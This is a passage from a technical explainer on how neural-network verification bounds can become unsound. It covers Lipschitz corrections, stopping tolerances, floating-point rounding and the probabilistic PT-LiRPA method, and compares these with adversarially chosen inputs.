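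The two modes differ more clearly in time, with the exact mode taking less than half as long as the envelope for tanh. The exact mode evaluates at most four points for each line, while the envelope requires a pass over every piece in the neuron's interval. Approximating tanh to within 0.0001 over its whole range takes about 120 chords, compared with about 85 for the sigmoid, which probably explains part of the difference between the tanh and sigmoid networks.

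A formula for the critical points is therefore worth using where one exists, mainly for speed. It also takes less programming than a hand-made relaxation. For the functions that both tools support, the relaxations take 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR. For the sigmoid, though, the older hand-made relaxation certified as many images as SLiR's exact mode did, in about two thirds of the time.

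## Ways a corrected bound can still be unsound

Even with a valid Lipschitz constant, a program can shift a bound by slightly less than the maximum violation and leave it unsound.

### The safe end of the stopping interval

Branch and bound narrows the maximum violation to an interval up to ε wide. Shifting the bound by less than the interval's upper end may leave it unsound.

For the line x − 2/9 and ε = 0.01, suppose the search starts with ten equal cells and computes a Lipschitz constant for each. The largest sampled violation is 0.0253, at x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. In the two cells next to 1/2, the violation has a slope of at most 0.2, so it cannot exceed 0.0253 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0353. The search stops because the two values differ by ε. The true maximum is 1/36, or 0.0278. The table shows how each end of the interval [0.0253, 0.0353] affects the line and the small network from the first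 section.

| Shift | Corrected line | Line minus parabola at 1/2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0253, largest sampled violation | x − 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.7475 |
| 0.0353, upper bound | x − 0.2575 | −0.0075 | 0.7575 |

The first bound on y is false, because the input (1, 0) produces 0.75.

The algorithm in Batten and colleagues' appendix returns the largest sampled violation. In the main text, they state that the true maximum lies between this value and this value plus ε. They then define the sound bound there using the exact maximum, without mentioning that ε must be added to the returned value.

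Adding ε to the returned number would be enough to make the corrected bound sound. When the search ends, each remaining cell's upper bound is at most ε above the largest violation sampled in that cell. The search discarded the other cells because their upper bounds were below a violation it had already sampled. No sampled violation exceeds the returned number, so no point of the region has a violation above the returned number plus ε.

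Batten and colleagues call the printed algorithm a simplified version of their implementation, so the implementation may include the missing ε. The omission does not show that any of their published results are wrong, but someone who implemented the algorithm as printed could get unsound bounds. With their tolerance of 0.01, a pixel's bound could be wrong by up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This error is small for one pixel, but errors add up across pixels. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights sum to 10, its computed input range could be too narrow by 0.1 at each end.

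Balunović and colleagues used the safe end in the rotated-digit example described earlier. Kern and colleagues require this in SLiR, where the shift for an upper envelope must be an overestimate of the maximum, and the shift for a lower envelope must come from an underestimate of the minimum.

Returning the upper bound is also safer than adding ε to the largest sampled violation when a search runs out of time. With only the four samples from the running example, the largest sampled violation is 0 and the upper bound is 1/6. If the search stopped there, adding ε = 0.01 would give a shift of 0.01, which is too small, while a shift of 1/6 would be loose but sound.

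### Bounds with several pieces

For a piecewise linear bound, Batten and colleagues search for each piece's violation only where that piece applies. This saves time, but the verifier must then shift all the pieces by the largest violation found.

The candidate lower bound max(x − 2/9, 4x/3 − 1/3) for x² is valid at the samples 0, 1/3 and 1. Its two pieces meet at x = 1/3. The first piece is higher to the left of this point and never exceeds x² there. The second is higher to the right and exceeds x² by up to 1/9. If the verifier lowers only the second piece by 1/9, the first piece becomes the higher one at x = 1/2, where it exceeds x² by 1/36. Lowering both pieces by 1/9 is sound, and the paper's formula does this by subtracting a single shift from their maximum.

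SLiR shifts each chord by its own amount, which is safe because it uses each shifted chord only on that chord's interval. But neighbouring chords may then no longer meet, so the envelope can jump at the boundary between their intervals. Kern and colleagues point out that evaluating only the left end of each piece is therefore not enough.

For example, take the chords of x² over [0, 2/3] and [2/3, 1], lowered by 1/9 and 1/36 respectively. At x = 2/3, the left piece has height 0.333 and the right piece 0.417. For a lower line with slope 0.9, the highest sound offset is −0.2025. Using only the right piece's height at x = 2/3 gives an offset of −0.183, which is too high. Including the left piece's height there lowers the offset to −0.267, which is sound.

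### Rounding errors

A linear-programming solver's tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶, does not make the bound unsound if the verifier recomputes the violations at the samples. The verifier must use the stored slope and offset for this, because the computer rounds them too.

Errors in the correction itself are more serious. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, both 2/9 and 1/36 round down. The sum of the two stored numbers is exactly halfway between 1/4 and the next smaller double-precision number. The standard rule for ties happens to round this sum up to 1/4, so the corrected line is the tangent x − 1/4. If the sum had been rounded down, the line would have been 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ too high at x = 1/2.

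Such an error is harmless in practice, but rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. In single precision, the 32-bit format common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so storing one value of a function such as 100x + sin x can cause an error of 0.000004. The violation is a small difference between two such values, so it includes the errors of both.

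Directed rounding is the strict remedy. Processors can round each result up or down instead of to the nearest number, and the program chooses the direction that makes the shift larger. For a lower bound, it rounds

- the line's value up and the function's value down
- the Lipschitz constant, the distance to the sample and their product up
- the final offset down

The function's value can be computed inaccurately, because an ordinary library routine for the exponential function may be off by more than the last digit and may not round in the chosen direction. An interval arithmetic library avoids this by returning two numbers certain to enclose the true value.

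Alternatively, the verifier can calculate normally, bound the total rounding error in advance, and add that amount to the shift. In the running example, computing x − c − x² for a stored constant c takes three operations with results no larger than 1. In single precision, each can be wrong by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ covers the sampled violation. This is tiny compared with ε = 0.01. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, the tightest Biktairov and Deshmukh tried on image classifiers, the allowance would be larger than the tolerance, and the verifier would need double precision.

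Backsubstitution must also account for rounding error, since it multiplies and adds the coefficients of thousands of linear bounds. A computed bound of 0.7999999 does not prove y ≤ 0.8 if the rounding error could be 0.000001.

### The network that actually runs

Careful rounding makes a bound valid for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network is a program that also rounds, so its output can differ from that function's exact value.

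Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then x, then −16,777,216, where x lies between 0.9 and 1. The exact result is x, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.9. In single precision, however, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding x leaves the sum unchanged and the neuron returns 0.

Directed rounding in the verifier may not reveal this. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, they cancel exactly and it gets a range of 0.9 to 1. That range is correct for the exact function but does not contain the deployed neuron's output. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size, so the deployed program's order may be unknown during verification.

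A verifier can allow for every order. When a program adds n numbers in single precision, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (sum of their absolute values),

whatever the order. For the neuron above, this is about 4, so the range widens to roughly −3 to 5 and the false proof fails. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 10, it is only 0.0006. The verifier must add such an allowance at every neuron and carry it through the later layers, which loosens the final bound.

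The example's weights are so large that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. For most networks, rounding probably matters only when a property holds by a very small amount. But someone who supplies a network for certification could deliberately include a neuron with such weights, to make the deployed program behave differently from the function the verifier checked.

### Ranges estimated from samples

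Every error described so far can be repaired to restore the guarantee. Some verifiers instead allow a small probability of error to get tighter bounds.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) applies this idea to pre-activation bounds. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the smallest and largest pre-activation value of each neuron. It uses these as l and u, then builds the usual linear relaxation and applies backsubstitution. The sampled range is never wider than the true one, so the lines are usually tighter, but they may fail to bound the activation for inputs that take a neuron outside its sampled range.

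Their basic guarantee has two parameters, a coverage R and a confidence ψ. With probability at least ψ, the final linear bound holds for at least a fraction R of the inputs in the region. For a single neuron, they give the number of samples as

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R).

For R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, the formula gives 4,603 samples. It follows from the probability, 0.999ⁿ, that all n samples miss the most extreme 0.1% of values. That argument covers only one end of the range, and 6,636 samples are needed for both ends together to leave out at most 0.1% of the inputs with the same confidence.

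With m neurons, the method divides the permitted failures among them, and the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m))/ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

for each neuron. For the same R and ψ, a network with 2,000 neurons would need about 24 million samples per neuron.

As with scenario optimization, this guarantee does not limit the size of the violation on the remaining inputs. If a function on [0, 1] is zero except for a peak of width 0.0005, there is a 10% chance that 4,603 random samples all miss the peak. However high the peak is, the guarantee still holds because the peak occupies less than 0.1% of the region.

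### Estimating the error of a sampled range

Marzari and colleagues first use a Lipschitz constant L to estimate how far the sampled minimum is from the true one. The error is at most Δ if some sample lies within Δ/L of the point where the minimum occurs. For d inputs, the chance that none of the n samples does is at most about

exp(−n·c·(Δ/L)ᵈ),

where c·(Δ/L)ᵈ is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius Δ/L. The formula assumes that the region has volume 1 and contains the whole ball. If the minimum is at a corner, the region contains only a 2ᵈ-th of the ball, and the chance of missing it is greater.

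For Δ/L = 0.1 and a confidence of 99%, the formula requires 24 samples with one input, 147 with two and about 18 billion with ten. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may become too loose to be informative when the region has many dimensions or L is large. Even with one input, the formula requires more samples than a grid would, since five evenly spaced samples on [0, 1] guarantee that every point is within 0.1 of a sample.

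They therefore use extreme value theory, which estimates the limits of a random quantity from its most extreme observed values. If the smallest sampled values lie close together, the true minimum is probably not far below them. The method extends each end of the range by an amount that depends on the distance between the two most extreme samples at that end and the shape of the distribution there.

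Each range then contains every possible input to the neuron with probability at least 1 − 2p, where p is the permitted chance of error at one end. For m neurons, the probability that all ranges are correct is at least 1 − 2mp. This is a stronger kind of guarantee because it covers every input in the region and the only randomness is in the verifier's choice of samples. However, it assumes that the extreme values follow a particular family of distributions, and the method must estimate the shape of that distribution from the same samples.

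The paper's own small example shows that the extended ranges can still be too narrow. The network has two inputs, and its true output range is −33 to 18.89. With 10,000 samples, the extended range is −34.02 to 18.83, which misses the maximum. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. It reaches 7 at the corner (2, 3), but its extended range stops at 6.99.

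PT-LiRPA computes its output range by applying linear relaxation to the estimated hidden ranges, rather than using the sampled output range. The result, −34.91 to 24.3, contains the true range and is tighter than the range of −42 to 24.3 from CROWN, the standard backsubstitution method that α-CROWN extends. Here the slack in the linear relaxation made up for the error in the hidden range, but this is not guaranteed in general.

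### What the weaker guarantee gains

Marzari and colleagues compared the largest pixel perturbation that each method could certify, averaged over 10 images per network. They ran PT-LiRPA with 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99%. The other two probabilistic methods were PROVEN, which combines linear relaxation with probability inequalities, and randomized smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier that adds random noise to its input. The table shows some of the results.

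| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

The largest improvement over CROWN was a factor of 3.62, on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. Sampling added less than a second in total for each network.

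An unsound method would also certify larger perturbations, so these figures alone do not show that the extra certificates are true. A comparison with exact results is better evidence. For one MNIST image, PT-LiRPA's ranges for all ten outputs contained the exact ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. For the first output, the exact range is [−17.26, −15.49], while PT-LiRPA gave [−17.44, −15.38] and α-CROWN gave [−17.77, −15.20].

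They also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, and tested it on four competition benchmarks. On two of these, the original verifier settled all 77 properties, and the probabilistic version reported the same numbers of safe and unsafe cases. On the other two, the original left 8 of 96 properties undecided within the time limit, and PT-LiRPA reported all 8 as safe. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, which had six of the undecided properties, the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. The paper does not confirm those eight answers with an exact verifier.

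The stated confidence may also be too high when the verifier splits the region. PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for each part, and the final answer is reliable only if the ranges are correct in every part the proof uses. Marzari and colleagues give a confidence of 1 − 2mp for the whole search, but adding up the failure probabilities over k parts gives only 1 − 2mpk, so p would have to shrink as k grows to keep the same confidence.

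### When an adversary chooses the input

Marzari and colleagues present their method as a complement to formal verification, for cases where a formal verifier gives no useful answer. A formal verifier rejects a whole region if it contains a single bad input, even one that would almost never occur. When disturbances come from sensor noise or small lighting changes, the share of inputs that cause an error can matter more than whether such an input exists. A bound that holds for 99.9% of the region is then useful, provided that the inputs in practice resemble the uniform random samples used for the estimate.

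An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, not at random. Suppose the attacker may change each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by one brightness level up or down, or leave it alone. There are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images, and 0.1% of them is still about 10³⁷¹. The attacker needs only one of these, and can find it by following the network's gradient.

Random samples are especially likely to miss the extremes when there are many inputs. If a neuron adds 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, its maximum is 784, which an attacker can reach by setting every input to 1. The largest sum among 350,000 random samples is typically only about 75, because the positive and negative inputs largely cancel. A range that stops at 75 would easily satisfy the coverage guarantee but would be useless against that attacker.

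The guarantee from extreme value theory covers every input, so it would protect against an adversary if its assumptions held. But those assumptions are hardest to check on rare inputs, which are the ones an attacker gains most from. The risk of a false certificate also grows with the number issued. If each of 100 certificates has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63%. A Lipschitz margin with a valid constant and careful rounding has no such failure rate and holds for every input in the region.
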